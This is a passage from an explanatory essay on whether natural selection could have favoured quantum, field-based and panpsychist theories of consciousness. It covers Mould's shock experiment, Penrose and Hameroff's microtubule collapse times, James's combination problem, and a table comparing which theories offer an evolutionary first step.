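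His proposal has the unusual strength of not assuming that pain already matches harmful situations. If pain always lowers the probability of the alternative in which it occurs, selection could produce that match. But the law, like Kent's weight, could have been reversed, and selection would then have produced fish that suffered whenever they were safe. Mould accepts that the argument works for any two experiences with opposite effects on probability, whatever they feel like.

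He tested the idea on himself. A pair of radiation counters determined at random whether his finger received a painful 80-volt shock. In 2,500 trials he received 1,244 shocks. When he replaced his finger with a resistor, the counters triggered the shock 1,261 times in another 2,500 trials. The difference of 17 is well within the standard deviation of about 35 expected by chance.

That standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a bias of 1%, and selection can act on much smaller advantages. Mould instead changed the hypothesis so that pain affects only superpositions that the brain itself creates, which makes it much harder to test. He also conceded that animals with this ability would not necessarily evolve faster or do better than unconscious ones.

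Kent's weighting law would also let selection develop the process gradually, but only if the patterns that produce experience help brains process information, as he assumes. Selection would first favour creatures that use those patterns and then creatures that produce more experience.

### Penrose on understanding

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose answers the objection that proving theorems about infinite sets didn't help early humans survive. He argues that selection favoured a general ability to understand rather than a specific ability to do mathematics. In his view, the general ability helped people build traps, grow crops and anticipate one another, and was later used for mathematics.

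This answer is reasonable, since people also read and drive with brains that evolved before books and cars, but it explains only why understanding was useful. As Dennett's example of chess programs shows, fallible algorithms could have provided the same benefits. Penrose still needs to explain why selection favored quantum collapse and by what steps brains came to use it.

Microtubules provide part of a starting point, since animals had them long before anything could have used them for thinking. Hameroff suggested in 1998 that small worms may have been the first animals with enough microtubules for consciousness, and that consciousness helped cause the Cambrian explosion, the rapid appearance of many new kinds of animal about 540 million years ago.

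However, Penrose's formula makes the first steps the hardest. The fewer tubulins take part in a superposition, the longer it has to last before it collapses. If a thousandth of the tubulins take part, as assumed earlier, Hameroff and Penrose's figures give these times for nervous systems of different sizes:

| Nervous system | Tubulins taking part | Time to collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 neurons | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 25 milliseconds |
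| A roundworm with 302 neurons | 3 × 10⁸ | 1.7 seconds |
| One neuron | 10⁶ | 8 minutes |

The worm's figure assumes that its neurons are as large as ours. They are much smaller, so the actual time would be longer. An eye can begin as a crude light-sensitive patch that selection improves, but the first animal to use Orch OR would have needed better protection against decoherence than a human brain does. That animal could have used a larger share of its tubulins, but it would then have had to entangle and shield nearly all of them.

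The benefit is also unclear. Random collapse gives a brain nothing that thermal noise wouldn't, and the proposed non-computable influence needs well-isolated superpositions. Early animals would therefore have had to evolve much of the isolation before it could help them understand anything. Parts of the isolation might have evolved for other reasons, as feathers probably did before flight, but Hameroff and Penrose would have to say what those reasons were.

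### If experience was there from the start

Panpsychists can say that selection never had to find consciousness, because some form of it is present in all matter and brains only organised it. James set out the reasoning in *The Principles of Psychology* in 1890. If evolution is gradual and experience can't appear suddenly from matter that has none, then something like experience must have existed from the beginning.

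James also explained why he wasn't satisfied with the idea that every particle has its own tiny experience. If twelve people each think of one word of a sentence, however hard they think, nobody is thinking the whole sentence. Likewise, tiny experiences in a brain's particles wouldn't explain why there is also one experience that belongs to the person. Philosophers now call this the combination problem.

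Poom discusses a version that tries to avoid the problem by starting with a single field that fills all of space, so there are no separate experiences to combine. He objects that a person's experience has structure and is about particular things, whereas the field has no such organisation, so the brain would have to provide it.

Natural selection can favour the combination of experiences if combined experiences make particles move in ways that the particles' own laws don't predict, but panpsychists then have to propose a new influence on neurons and explain how it works. If combination doesn't change how particles move, selection can favour only the physical arrangement, and the animal has whatever experience goes with that arrangement, whether or not the experience suits it.

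A panpsychist can reply that experience is what physical forces are like from the inside, so selection that favours an arrangement also favours the experience. This view gives experience a causal role without new physics, but it leaves psychophysical harmony unexplained.

### Which theories have a first step?

The theories differ most in what they say was available to the first animals that could have used the process.

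| Theory | What early animals would have had | Whether small improvements could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| McFadden's and Poom's fields | Electric fields that already affected neurons | Yes |
| Pockett's field | Electric fields | No, because the conscious field has no effect on behaviour |
| Radical pairs | Some reactions that produce them, though nobody has shown that they affect firing | Yes, if the products affect firing |
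| Fisher's nuclear spins | Phosphate and calcium, but perhaps no entangled clusters | Possibly, by changing transmitter release |
| Penrose and Hameroff | Microtubules, but no known shielded superpositions | Unclear, because smaller superpositions must last longer |
| Undiscovered force | No known effect on neurons | Only with some way to amplify it |
| Collapse with standard probabilities | A link that the law itself provides | No, because average behaviour stays the same |
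| Kent's and Mould's altered probabilities | A link that the law itself provides | Yes, if the law favours useful behaviour |
| Panpsychism without new forces | Experience in all matter | Only improvements in the physical arrangement |

Electromagnetic field theories are the only ones that give selection a starting point that experimenters have measured in neurons and that genes can change in known ways. Researchers could test this account further by breeding flies or mice whose neurons are more or less sensitive to fields and comparing how well they learn. If the more sensitive animals learned better, and synapses didn't explain the difference, that would be good evidence that selection could have favoured the brain's use of its field. The experiment couldn't show whether the field produces conscious experience, because the result would be the same either way.
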